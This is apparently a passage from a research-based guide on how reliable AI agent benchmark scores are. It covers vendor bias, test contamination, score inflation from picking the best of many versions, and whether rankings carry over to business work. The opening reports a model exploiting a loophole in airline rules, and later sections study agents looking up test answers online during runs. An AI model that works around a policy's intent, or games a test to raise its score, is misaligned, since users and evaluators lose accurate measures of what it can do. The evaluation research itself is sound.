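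Anthropic's work on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, shows how much scores can change when a competitor corrects a benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes found a loophole in the airline's rules, for example by upgrading a passenger whose ticket did not allow changes and then changing the flight. The original grading counted only a refusal as correct. Anthropic corrected this and other faults, and the model's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only 7 points, so the corrections also turned a tie into a 10-point lead for the newer model. Anthropic published both sets of scores, sent its corrections to the benchmark's builders and advised against using the airline tasks to compare models.

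Laboratories' self-reported scores are not always too high. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld, and XLANG Lab later measured 62.9%. A more common limitation is that laboratories test only some competitors' models. Anthropic's table for Opus 4.5 has OSWorld scores for three Claude models but none for Google's or OpenAI's models.

Data companies such as Snorkel AI, which supported OSWorld 2.0, have a reason to prefer hard tasks, though not to favour one model over another. A benchmark that exposes models' weaknesses can create demand for data that might fix them.

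### The case for vendors

Vendors know things about business work that university researchers would struggle to learn. Zapier can see which workflows its customers fail to automate, and ServiceNow and Salesforce know how people use their products. Vendors can also build graders that check the right records. ServiceNow's WorkArena was the only benchmark without a wrong verdict in the audit of failed runs.

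Maintaining a benchmark is expensive, as the repair of OSWorld showed, but vendors can pay for it. A company that uses its own benchmark to choose models also has a reason to keep repairing it, while a research group may move on to its next project.

Vendors can also limit the effect of their own bias. UiPath published UI-CUBE's code, so readers can inspect the tasks and the grading scripts. Zapier keeps some of its tasks private and lets another organisation run them. Some vendors publish unflattering results. UiPath's best agent failed four out of five complex tasks, and Salesforce reports significantly lower success rates on its own benchmark, SCUBA, than on OSWorld.

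### What to ask about a published score

A buyer can put the following questions to whoever published the number:

- Who ran each agent? UiPath ran all five in UI-CUBE. XLANG Lab normally runs the agents on its verified list, but it allows "trusted" institutions to send in their own records instead.
- How many steps and attempts did each agent have, and how much reasoning? UiPath's OSWorld-Verified score was 64.4% with 50 steps and 67.1% with 100. Simular's agent went from 66.0% with one attempt to 72.6% with ten.
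- Did the competitors have the same tools, and were they the newest versions available at the time? If only the builder's agent had a specialised scaffold, the buyer should ask for a run of the same model without it.
- Did anyone change the tasks or the grading, and did they rescore the competitors as well? When Anthropic rewrote the grading instructions for BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, it also regraded GPT-5's answers, and GPT-5's score rose from 70.1% to 72.9%.
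- Can an outsider rerun the winning agent as well as the tasks? UI-CUBE's tasks are public, but UiPath describes Screen Agent as proprietary. OSWorld's rules require developers to disclose their agent's code, but allow them to keep access to the model private.
- Does the score belong to the version now on sale? UiPath's *June 2026* (2026) release notes add GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to the models that customers can choose in ScreenPlay, and UiPath's UI-CUBE page has no score for either.

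## Contamination and tuning to the test

An agent's score can be too high even when the tasks are fair and the grader works, because the agent or its makers may have had access to the test. This can happen in four ways:

- The model's training data includes the test tasks or their answers.
- The agent finds the answers during the run, usually on the web.
- The developer trains the model in an environment modelled on the benchmark.
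- The developer tries many versions of an agent on the test and publishes the best score.

Public benchmarks such as OSWorld are the most exposed to contamination, because anyone can copy their tasks, train on them or search for them. Domain-specific benchmarks vary more in how exposed they are. Some vendors keep their tasks private, but a company's own test can leak internally.

### Test tasks in the training data

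OSWorld's tasks are online, along with the files that show what finished work should look like. Epoch AI rates the benchmark's contamination risk as medium. Some researchers openly train on its tasks, which lets others see how this affects scores.

In *ComputerSD*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 222 of the 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks and held out the other 139, which use the Chrome browser or several programs. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. One version of the training used only the final result of each attempt. The other, also called ComputerSD, added feedback on each step.

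| Model and training | 222 training tasks | 139 tasks kept back | All 361 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 40.5% | 23.0% | 33.8% |
| – with ordinary reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 21.6% | 37.9% |
| – with ComputerSD | 47.5% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| EvoCUA-8B, before training | 47.3% | 31.6% | 41.3% |
| – with ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.2% | 30.2% | 43.8% |
| – with ComputerSD | 55.7% | 35.4% | 47.9% |

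Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score from 33.8% to 37.9% and EvoCUA-8B's by 2.5 points, but neither model improved on the 139 tasks held out of training. Both scored 1.4 points lower on those tasks, a difference of about two tasks that may be chance. A reader who saw only the overall scores would not know that the gains came entirely from the training tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B may still have learned something more general, because its score on WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of Windows tasks outside its training, rose from 19.2% to 23.3%. EvoCUA-8B's score there hardly changed.

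ComputerSD also improved both models on the held-out tasks, so training on test tasks can teach skills that carry over. But the gains were larger on the training tasks, perhaps partly because the held-out tasks involved unfamiliar programs.

Keeping the test private prevents this kind of leak but not others. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, give the example of a private medical test written from published case reports, which a model may have read in training. They count prior access as contamination only if it lets the system score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Learning Salesforce's menus from public manuals does not make a model's score misleading, because the model will still know those menus at work.

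### Answers found during the run

An agent with web access may be able to look up the answer to a public task. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that this can happen even when the tasks are newer than the model.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar et al., 2025) tested three Perplexity search agents on general-knowledge and science questions. For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, the agents found copies of the test with answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Across the test sets, blocking the site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. A drop of that size on 3% of the questions changes the overall score by at most half a point.

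Older tests can leak much more. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six sets of medical questions. On one set, taken from Indian entrance exams, their main agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions. They estimate that such leaks inflated scores by up to 4%.

Test answers can leak often without inflating scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 US medical exam questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can explain very little of its score.

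Both studies used questions rather than computer tasks. OSWorld's virtual machines have internet access, so an agent could in principle download the finished file, but Epoch AI knows of no case where one has. AutomationBench is less exposed to this risk because its agents send requests to simulated applications instead of the web.

Benchmark builders can also block web access. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised set of programming tasks, lets agents connect only to the model and grades each solution in a clean copy of the project. The best agents still solve up to 99.4% of its 642 tasks, so a very high score does not require looking up answers. But the tasks are public, and blocking web access does not prevent models from being trained on them.

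### Leaks inside a company

Dong and colleagues name two risks for private company tests but measure neither. One is internal leakage, in which the answers are in the index the agent searches, and the other is process leakage, in which logs from the test end up in training.

Suppose a company builds a test from 200 old support cases whose correct resolutions it knows, and the agent can search an index of the company's documents. If the index still includes the resolutions of those 200 cases, the agent can copy them instead of working them out. A new case will have no resolution to copy. The company should remove the test cases' resolutions from the index, along with any emails or notes written after those cases were opened. Other resolved cases can stay, because the agent will have them in real work too.

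Test cases can leak into an agent through a company's own logs, months after the test. The company logs the instruction, the agent's steps and the verdict for every test run. An engineer looking for good examples may then train the next version on the successful runs or add them to its prompt. The next test score then partly reflects the agent's memory of the same cases. Labelling the logs as test data and replacing some of the cases before each test would reduce this risk.

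A company that tests an outside model sends its test tasks to the model's provider, so it should check whether the provider may train on them. The same applies to any private benchmark, including Zapier's.

### AutomationBench's public and private tasks

AutomationBench has 600 public tasks, 100 for each business function, and more than 600 private ones. Zapier releases the public tasks for research and computes its leaderboard from the private ones. A developer can study and train on the public tasks without seeing the private tasks that determine its official score.

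The private set is harder than the public set. Shepard and Salimans started it from a similar mix of tasks, then hardened it further so that agents could not do well by mastering a few known kinds of difficulty. A developer's score on the public tasks therefore comes from an easier test and does not belong in a ranking with leaderboard scores.

The difference between an agent's two scores does not cleanly measure contamination either:

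public score − private score = effect of the extra hardening + effect of contamination + chance

Suppose an agent scores 50% on the public tasks and 35% on the private ones. The extra hardening of the private tasks could account for all 15 points. To separate hardening from contamination, Zapier could run a second agent that also scores 50% on the public tasks but cannot have trained on them. If the second agent scored 38% on the private tasks, hardening would explain about 12 points of the first agent's drop, and contamination and chance would explain the other three or so.

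The second agent needs a similar public score because hardening may lower the scores of weak and strong agents by different amounts. A good match for today's leaders will be hard to find. Models from before the benchmark's release in April 2026 cannot have trained on the published tasks, but the best model at launch completed only 9.9% of the private ones. A simpler solution would be to keep some tasks private without hardening them further.

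### Benchmarks as training environments

Zapier built AutomationBench with software from Prime Intellect, which sells tools for training models. According to Prime Intellect's *How Zapier Turned AutomationBench Into a Continuous Agent Improvement Loop*, a developer can go from testing a model to training it in the same environment with one command. Zapier suggests using partial credit as the reward in training because it gives the model more information than a pass or fail. Zapier found weaknesses in the grading during its training runs and fixed them.

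Training on the public tasks can teach a model general skills, such as searching persistently and following company policies, as well as details of the benchmark's environment, such as its 47 simulated applications and the traps it often uses. Both would help on the private tasks, so keeping those tasks private does not separate general skill from familiarity with the benchmark. A company whose agents use other tools might see a smaller improvement than the one on the leaderboard.

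AutomationBench scores can also rise quickly without any training on the benchmark. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, generated 1,535 command-line tasks across 25 professional fields, checked them for overlap with the benchmarks, and trained a mid-sized model on 2,852 recorded runs. The model's AutomationBench score rose from 5.5% to 17.2%, and its partial credit from 26.4% to 49.7%. Most of this gain probably came from the model getting better at long tasks in general. The 17.2% was presumably on the public tasks, so it doesn't show that the model matches Claude Fable 5, which scored 17.4% on the leaderboard.

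General benchmarks may favour familiar environments too. *OS-Omni* (2026) tests agents on 300 long tasks across several operating systems. All three leading models beat people on Linux, the system OSWorld uses, but the best results were 25.6 points below people on macOS and 33.5 points below on iOS. Training mostly on Linux would produce this pattern, but so would harder tasks on Apple's systems or human testers who knew those systems better.

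### Choosing a version by its test score

A developer can inflate a score without training on the test at all. If it tries ten scaffolds on OSWorld and publishes the best result, that result will include some luck. Suppose the k versions it tries are equally good, with a true success rate p on tasks of this kind. The expected inflation on a benchmark of N tasks is approximately:

inflation = z × √(p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) / N)

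Here ρ is the correlation between two versions' results on the same tasks, and z depends on the number of versions and is 1.54 for ten. If ρ is 0.5, choosing the best of ten versions adds about 2 points to a true score of 86% on OSWorld-Verified's 361 tasks, and almost 5 points to a true score of 30% on OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks. Choosing the best version inflates scores more on a smaller benchmark, especially when scores are far from 0% and 100%.

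Researchers sometimes choose versions this way openly. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) describes a model trained and evaluated on the same 222 OSWorld tasks, and reports the version that scored best. Vendors that own a benchmark can test their agents on it as often as they like. Zapier's private tasks offer more protection, since developers have to ask Zapier for each official run.

Published reports rarely contain enough detail to estimate the effect. Angulo and colleagues had two outside reviewers examine system cards, benchmark papers and independent evaluations. Of the 38 documents in the final results, 13% fully described the scaffold, budget and number of attempts behind a score. None addressed all five types of contamination that the researchers distinguish.

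### Tests with fresh tasks

An agent that has learned the test rather than the skill should do worse on new tasks of the same difficulty. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) checked for this in 13 agents on Android phones. It combined 48 tasks from AndroidWorld, a public benchmark, with 52 new ones, and set up the tasks both in AndroidWorld's 11 apps and in 41 other apps that do the same jobs.

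| | AndroidWorld's apps | Other apps |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's tasks | 46.0% | 32.7% |
| New tasks | 45.2% | 31.4% |

New tasks hardly changed the average, so most of the agents show little sign of having memorised the old ones. New apps lowered the average by about 13 points. The agents may have learned AndroidWorld's apps in training, or the new apps may be harder to use. Tran and colleagues checked that a person could complete every task, but that does not show that the apps are equally easy.

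UI Voyager-4B, a small model trained to operate screens, scored 53.9% on AndroidWorld's tasks but only 23.2% on new tasks in the same apps. The other 12 agents scored an average of 1.7 points higher on the new tasks. Training on AndroidWorld's tasks would explain UI Voyager's drop, which an average across all 13 agents would hide.

A larger drop in score can be weaker evidence of overfitting. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 new desktop tasks, selected for difficulty, and compared agents' results with their published OSWorld-Verified scores. GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified to 68.3% on the new tasks, while GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, a small model specialised in operating screens, fell from 52.3% to 5.7%. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small general model, also fell, from 41.8% to 7.8%, so much of GUI-OWL's drop may just show that small models cope badly with harder tasks.

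Another approach is to compare tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published scientific findings, found no consistent advantage on older tasks of similar difficulty. On hard tasks, a GPT-5 agent averaged 31.0 on the newer ones and 22.6 on the older ones. This is consistent with no contamination, although with so few tasks a modest effect could go undetected.

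By the same reasoning, the fall from OSWorld-Verified to OSWorld 2.0 is not evidence of contamination, because longer tasks alone could cause a fall of this size. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take agents roughly ten times as many steps. At the same reliability per step, Claude Opus 4.8's score would fall from 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified to about 0.835¹⁰, or 16%, which is slightly below the 20.6% it actually scored. This calculation is crude, and it does not rule out contamination in the original score.

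### Checks an outsider can run

Most of these checks compare an agent with itself under two conditions, so they need enough tasks to detect a difference. If an agent succeeds on about 80% of tasks, a comparison of 50 original tasks with 50 new ones has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. With 200 of each, the margin is about 8 points. Comparing two versions of the same tasks pair by pair usually narrows the margin.

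It also helps to run a second agent that is unlikely to have seen the test. If both agents' scores fall equally, the new tasks are probably just harder.

| Check | Result if the score is inflated | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Change names, numbers and files, but keep the work the same | The score falls by more than it varies between repeated runs | The changes made some tasks harder or broke them |
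| Write new tasks for the same software | The agent falls much further than others, as UI Voyager-4B did | The new tasks need a skill this agent lacks |
| Move the same tasks to other software | The score falls, which suggests familiarity with the original programs | The other software is harder to use |
| Compare tasks from before and after the end of the training data | The agent does better on older tasks of equal difficulty | The difficulty ratings are wrong |
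| Block the web and read the logs of earlier runs | The score falls, and the logs show pages with the test's answers | The agent needed the web for legitimate research |
| Remove the test cases' answers from a company's search index | The score falls on those cases | The company removed other useful documents too |
| Ask the developer for separate results on tasks it did not train on | The gains are mostly on the training tasks | The other tasks use unfamiliar programs |
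| Fix the agent's settings, then run it on tasks that nobody used to choose them | The score is lower than the published one | The new tasks are harder |

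## Whether a ranking carries over

A buyer may be able to choose between two agents without accurate scores, as long as the ranking is right. If the leader on a general benchmark also does better on business tasks, the large gap between the two kinds of score matters much less. The evidence suggests that general benchmarks can separate strong agents from weak ones but are unreliable for ranking closely matched agents.

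Four leading models from spring 2026 have scores on both OSWorld-Verified and AutomationBench. Both benchmarks rank them, from worst to best, as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match one time in 24. But the companies also released the models in this order, so the match may only show that newer models are better at most things. If so, it is of little help to buyers, who usually choose between models of about the same age.

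Two newer models seem to rank in opposite order on the two benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead of Gemini 4 Argon on OSWorld 2.0, by 77.9% to 69.2% in partial credit, but far behind it on AutomationBench, by 31.4% to 51.3%. The reversal is likely but not certain, because Google's OSWorld 2.0 run was partial and the safety filter affected Fable 5.1's results.

### SCUBA

Salesforce's SCUBA benchmark is a more direct test. Dai and colleagues picked computer-use agents that did well on the OSWorld leaderboard and ran them on 300 tasks in a real Salesforce test account. The tasks are five variants each of 60 templates, based on interviews with administrators, sales staff and service staff. In one task, the agent has to create a sales territory with three selection rules, which takes a person 31 steps across eight pages. Scripts check the resulting records and settings through Salesforce's APIs.

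Some agents saw only screenshots. Others ran in browser-use, a scaffold that also gives the model a numbered list of the buttons, links and fields on a web page, so it can choose an item by number instead of aiming the mouse. Dai and colleagues ran every agent without help and then with demonstrations, which were short plans that GPT-5 wrote from recordings of people doing the same task or a similar one.

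| Model and scaffold | Input | Without help | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in browser-use | Page elements and screenshot | 51.3% | 53.8% |
| o3 in browser-use | Page elements and screenshot | 45.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in browser-use | Page elements and screenshot | 34.7% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in browser-use | Page elements and screenshot | 31.0% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5 in Agent S2.5 | Screenshot | 39.0% | 40.4% |
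| Claude Sonnet 4 | Screenshot | 27.0% | 47.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | Screenshot | 16.0% | 28.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Screenshot | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| OpenCUA-7B | Screenshot | 0.7% | 5.4% |

Dai and colleagues stress that small open models such as UI-TARS and OpenCUA, which anyone can download, do well on OSWorld but score below 5% on SCUBA. Agents built on closed models reach up to 39% on SCUBA. That was the best result from screenshots alone, and the model used, GPT-5, scored 51.3% in the browser-use framework.

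The top of the OSWorld ranking did carry over to SCUBA. According to Dai and colleagues, scaffolds like Agent S2.5 tend to lead on OSWorld, and Agent S2.5 also led the screenshot agents on SCUBA. But once the agents had demonstrations, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 12 points behind Agent S2.5 to seven points ahead. A company that writes instructions for its agents might therefore prefer a different agent than a company that doesn't.

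A spending limit can change a ranking too. With demonstrations, Claude and Gemini tied at 46.2% in browser-use. When Dai and colleagues stopped each task at $0.50, Gemini scored 39.8% and Claude 23.8%.

The ranking of agents can differ even between two business benchmarks. On SCUBA, Claude Sonnet 4 beat OpenAI's computer-use agent by 11 points using screenshots. On the complex tasks in UiPath's UI-CUBE, OpenAI's agent was one point ahead of a Claude 4 agent.

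### Why the small open models did so badly

Unfamiliar software explains part of the low scores. Salesforce staff usually need training, and a demonstration gives an agent some of the same knowledge. With demonstrations, Claude's score from screenshots rose from 27.0% to 47.7%. This slightly overstates the effect, because the percentages with demonstrations are consistent with 260 tasks rather than 300. Claude scored about 31% on those 260 tasks without demonstrations, so the demonstrations added about 16 points. They helped even when they showed only a similar task, which suggests Claude was not just copying the steps.

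The small open models gained much less, and both stayed below 10%. If they had lacked only knowledge of Salesforce, the written plans should have helped them more. Dai and colleagues conclude that these models cannot use demonstrations effectively. UI-TARS also tended to answer questions in Chinese characters, which lowered its score.

Narrow training on screen tasks could explain this weakness, but so could the models' small size. Dai and colleagues did not test a large open model or a small general one, so their results cannot show how much each factor contributes.

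The scaffold also affects how well a model does. In one task, Claude had to press an "Add" button, but under one scaffold it clicked the word "Add" beside it. That scaffold logged the click but not whether it had worked, so Claude assumed it had and moved on. In browser-use, Claude chose the button by number and got it right. Agent S2.5 also missed the button at first, but it checks the result of each action, so it noticed the mistake and tried again.

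Browser-use's original software missed some controls on Salesforce's pages, which made many tasks impossible. Dai and colleagues rewrote much of that software, and say the scores would have been significantly worse without the changes. The rewrite gave Browser-use an advantage that many buyers would have to build themselves.

### A newer tie to test

SCUBA's published results date from 2025. The version of the paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference repeats them, and there seem to be no published scores for newer models.

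Specialised agents have improved greatly on OSWorld since then. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified for an agent that sees only screenshots and uses only the mouse and keyboard. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% under the same 100-step limit, a difference of less than one task out of 360. Running both on SCUBA would show whether a specialised agent can still match a leading general model on OSWorld and fall far behind it on business software.

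Small differences in published scores may also come from the test settings. According to *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), XLANG Lab's score for Fable 5 covers 358 tasks, while its score of 83.4% for Claude Opus 5 covers 360 tasks. If the tasks missing from the full set of 361 were counted as failures, Fable 5's lead would shrink from 2.6 points to about 2.1. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) warns against treating such scores as a controlled comparison because the scaffolds differ.

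### A formula for reliability

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much rankings depend on test conditions. Their Stanford-led study covers 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. All but about 900 of the runs come from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and involve 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The study counts the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

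The researchers split the variation in results into parts. Some models are better in general, while others do well only on certain tasks, in certain scaffolds or on certain benchmarks. Whether a part counts as signal or noise depends on what the reader wants to rank:

reliability = signal / (signal + noise)

A reliability of 1 means that the same order would appear with new tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. A reliability of 0 means that the order is all noise. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, with t tasks and s scaffolds, the formula is:

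reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s))

M is the variance (a measure of spread) due to lasting differences between models. MT is the variance from different models suiting different tasks, MS is the variance from different models suiting different scaffolds, and E is the remaining variance, including luck. The formula omits any benefit that a scaffold gives every model equally, because it doesn't change their order.

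Suppose M = 1, MT = 2, MS = 1 and E = 3.3:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Noise | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

Using ten times as many tasks hardly improves the ranking, because most of the noise comes from having only two scaffolds. Spreading the original 100 runs over more scaffolds improves it more.

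A buyer who will use one particular scaffold wants to rank agents rather than models. Differences between scaffolds then count as signal:

reliability = (M + S + MS) / (M + S + MS + (MT + ST + E)/t)

S is the variance from some scaffolds being better overall, and ST is the variance from different scaffolds suiting different tasks. With S = 1, ST = 2 and 50 tasks, the reliability is 3 / 3.15, or 0.95. The same runs can therefore rank agents very reliably but models rather poorly.

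### Reliable for agents, less so for models

Hardy and colleagues found this pattern on all nine benchmarks. Reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for agents and from 0.15 to 0.84 for models. The table shows five of the nine. GAIA's questions require several steps of web browsing, file reading or calculation. Online-Mind2Web's tasks are on live websites.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for agents | Reliability for models | For models with unlimited tasks |
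|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

More tasks would add at most about 0.10, and the airline tasks would gain the most. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, but its ranking of models is the least reliable. The same models can rank very differently there under two different scaffolds, while their rankings on CORE-Bench Hard mostly agree.

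These estimates are rough because each benchmark has results from only two or three scaffolds. The reliability between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web is 0.15, but its 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.58. The estimates also depend on which models are compared. A benchmark may easily separate a leading model from a weak one but rank several leading models unreliably.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* supports the finding that rankings of agents are fairly stable. It used a subset of a benchmark's tasks to predict results on the full set, for agents whose scaffolds weren't used to choose the subset. With the best selection method, it ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, but it predicted their scores much less accurately. This shows that a ranking can hold when the tasks change within one benchmark, but not that it carries over to another.

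Hardy and colleagues also found that scores are less reliable than rankings. For several benchmarks, the reliability of a model's absolute score stays near zero even with more tasks, because changing the tasks or scaffold can raise or lower every model's score. They conclude that none of the nine benchmarks gives reliable absolute scores.

### Combining benchmarks

The estimated reliability of a general ranking of models rises from about 0.44 to 0.75 when the same number of tasks is spread over all nine benchmarks instead of one. Each benchmark favours some models, and these advantages partly cancel out across several benchmarks.

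By the study's central estimates, lasting differences between models have a variance of 0.61. With one benchmark of about 124 tasks and one scaffold, the noise is about 0.74, which gives a reliability of 0.45. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks lowers the noise to 0.23 and raises the reliability to 0.73. The published figures differ slightly because they account for the uncertainty in each estimate.

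Combining benchmarks can also save money. Running the full set cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. But leaving out CORE-Bench Hard lowered the reliability more than leaving out any other benchmark, because it distinguishes models especially well.

A combined ranking may carry over to business tasks too. Hardy and colleagues removed the airline tasks, estimated each model's general strength from the other eight benchmarks, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from τ²-bench, which covers customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. The two rankings agreed on the order of 14 of 15 pairs of models. A plain average of scores, which does not adjust for differences in the tasks and scaffolds each model had, agreed on only 10. This is the best evidence that general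 strength predicts the ranking on a business benchmark, but it comes from only six models.

### General and business rankings compared

Hardy and colleagues also compared the benchmarks with each other using Kendall's τ (unrelated to the τ in τ-bench), which measures how well two rankings agree. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, two rankings order a fraction (τ + 1)/2 of all pairs the same way, so a τ of 0.3 means they agree on 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

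The airline tasks are the only business test among the nine benchmarks, which do not include OSWorld. This leaves three pairs, each matching a general benchmark with the airline tasks. The table adds three specialised benchmarks for comparison.

| Benchmark compared with τ-bench's airline tasks | Type of work | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order | τ expected if the true order were identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
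| GAIA | General questions with tools | 0.36 | 68% | 0.28 |
| Online-Mind2Web | General web tasks | 0.32 | 66% | 0.19 |
| AssistantBench | General web research | 0.18 | 59% | 0.21 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing research | 0.58 | 79% | 0.49 |
| USACO | Programming contests | 0.07 | 54% | 0.31 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairing software | 0.02 | 51% | 0.38 |

The three general benchmarks agree with the customer service ranking on only 59% to 68% of pairs, but they may be better guides to it than these figures suggest, because noise makes any two rankings look less alike than they are. If two benchmarks measured the same ability, the expected correlation between their results would be only about √(reliability of one × reliability of the other). For Online-Mind2Web and the airline tasks, this is √(0.15 × 0.57), or 0.29, which corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.19.

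The last column repeats this calculation for each benchmark. All three general benchmarks agree with the airline tasks about as well as one would expect if the true order were the same. So a single pair of benchmarks is too noisy to show whether general and business rankings truly differ. The calculation is rough, partly because several benchmarks share a scaffold, which can make their rankings more alike.

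The two programming benchmarks agree with the airline tasks much less than noise alone would predict. A model's rank in programming therefore seems to be a poor guide to its rank in customer service.

Chance could also explain some of the agreement. Online-Mind2Web has results for only 13 models, and two unrelated rankings of 13 models would have a τ at least as far from zero as 0.32 about one time in seven.

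Krsteski and colleagues looked for a common ranking in a larger set of results, covering up to 169 models and 28 benchmarks. If every benchmark ranked the models the same way, one underlying factor would explain nearly all the variation in their ranks. The strongest factor explained only 25% to 33.5%. When they grouped the benchmarks by type of work, including screen-based tasks and enterprise workflows, the strongest factor explained 54.8%. Averages over several benchmarks agree more closely than single benchmarks do, as Hardy and colleagues' results would suggest. Krsteski and colleagues filled in missing results with average values, which probably makes the common factor look weaker than it is.

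### One model with three sets of tools

A change of tools can matter more than the choice between two leading models. Shepard and Salimans ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 on AutomationBench with three sets of tools:

| Tools | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search through raw API descriptions | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| Search through Zapier's own, simpler actions | 12.8% | 2.0% |
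| Only the Zapier actions the task needs | 14.3% | 3.8% |

Gemini stayed well ahead of Haiku throughout, but the choice of tools could change the order of the leading models. With the raw APIs, Claude Opus 4.7 in first place led GPT-5.4 in third by only 2.3 points, while Zapier's simpler actions raised Gemini's score by 3.2 points. Shepard and Salimans report that some models benefit much more than others from a narrower set of tools, so a buyer cannot adjust for the tools by adding the same number of points to every score.

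The third set of tools is also easier than most real work, because someone has already chosen the right actions. It resembles a workflow that a company has set up in advance. The first set is more like giving an agent access to many systems and letting it work out what to do.

Reasoning effort also affects the ranking. GPT-5.4 scored 7.6% with high reasoning effort but 1.2% with reasoning turned off, slightly below Haiku. It therefore beats Haiku on business tasks only at some reasoning settings.

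### Similar scores on different tasks

Shepard and Salimans used the Jaccard similarity to measure the small overlap between the AutomationBench tasks that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved:

Jaccard similarity = tasks both solved / tasks at least one solved

The similarity is 1 if both models solved exactly the same tasks and 0 if they solved none in common. For Opus and Gemini it was 0.17. At their scores, Opus would have solved 99 of 1,000 tasks and Gemini 96. They would have had about 29 solved tasks in common, and at least one of them would have solved about 166, so the similarity is 29/166.

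On these figures, Opus would have solved about 70 tasks that Gemini failed, and Gemini about 67 that Opus failed. When exactly one of them succeeded, it was Opus only 51% of the time. Knowing that Opus ranks first therefore barely helps predict which of the two will handle a particular workflow. Different agents also lead in different business functions on Zapier's leaderboard.

Some of the difference may be luck, since each score comes from a single run. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 200 tasks out of 1,000 and never solves the others. It will score about 10% every time, but two of its runs will share only about 50 of the 150 tasks that at least one of them solves, a similarity of 0.33. Shepard and Salimans found that total scores usually vary by less than one point between runs, but an agent can get a similar total by solving different tasks. Comparing two runs of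 Opus would show how much of the difference is luck.

A new scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. A scaffold may help with some tasks and hurt with others, leaving the total score about the same. A company that changes its scaffold should retest its important workflows, even if the benchmark score stays the same.

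### How far to trust a ranking

A ranking from a general benchmark is good enough to rule out much weaker agents. For example, a buyer who dropped the small open models from a Salesforce project in 2025 would have been right, whether or not the agents were given demonstrations.

A general benchmark's ranking is much less useful for choosing between models with similar scores. If a general and a business benchmark agree on about two-thirds of pairs, a buyer who picks the model ranked higher on the general benchmark will get the one that does worse on the business benchmark about a third of the time. The risk is probably smaller when one model leads by a wide margin on several general benchmarks, and greater when it leads by only a few points on one.

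The ranking should also cover the agents on offer, with their own scaffolds and tools. Hardy and colleagues' high reliability figures apply to fixed agents on new tasks of the same kind, not to a different type of work or to a model the buyer plans to put in a different scaffold.

Even a correct ranking does not show whether the better agent is good enough or worth its price. When AutomationBench launched, Opus 4.7 ranked first but failed nine tasks out of ten. It cost $1.80 per task, compared with $0.54 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored only 0.3 points lower.

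## Variation between workflows and between runs

A model's scores can differ more between two kinds of work than the best scores differ between two benchmarks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 tasks in five business areas, using the same scaffold and the same strict grading. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of the retail tasks and 8% of the car insurance tasks. That gap of about 60 points is larger than the 39-point gap between the best OSWorld-Verified score and Gemini 4 Argon's score on AutomationBench.

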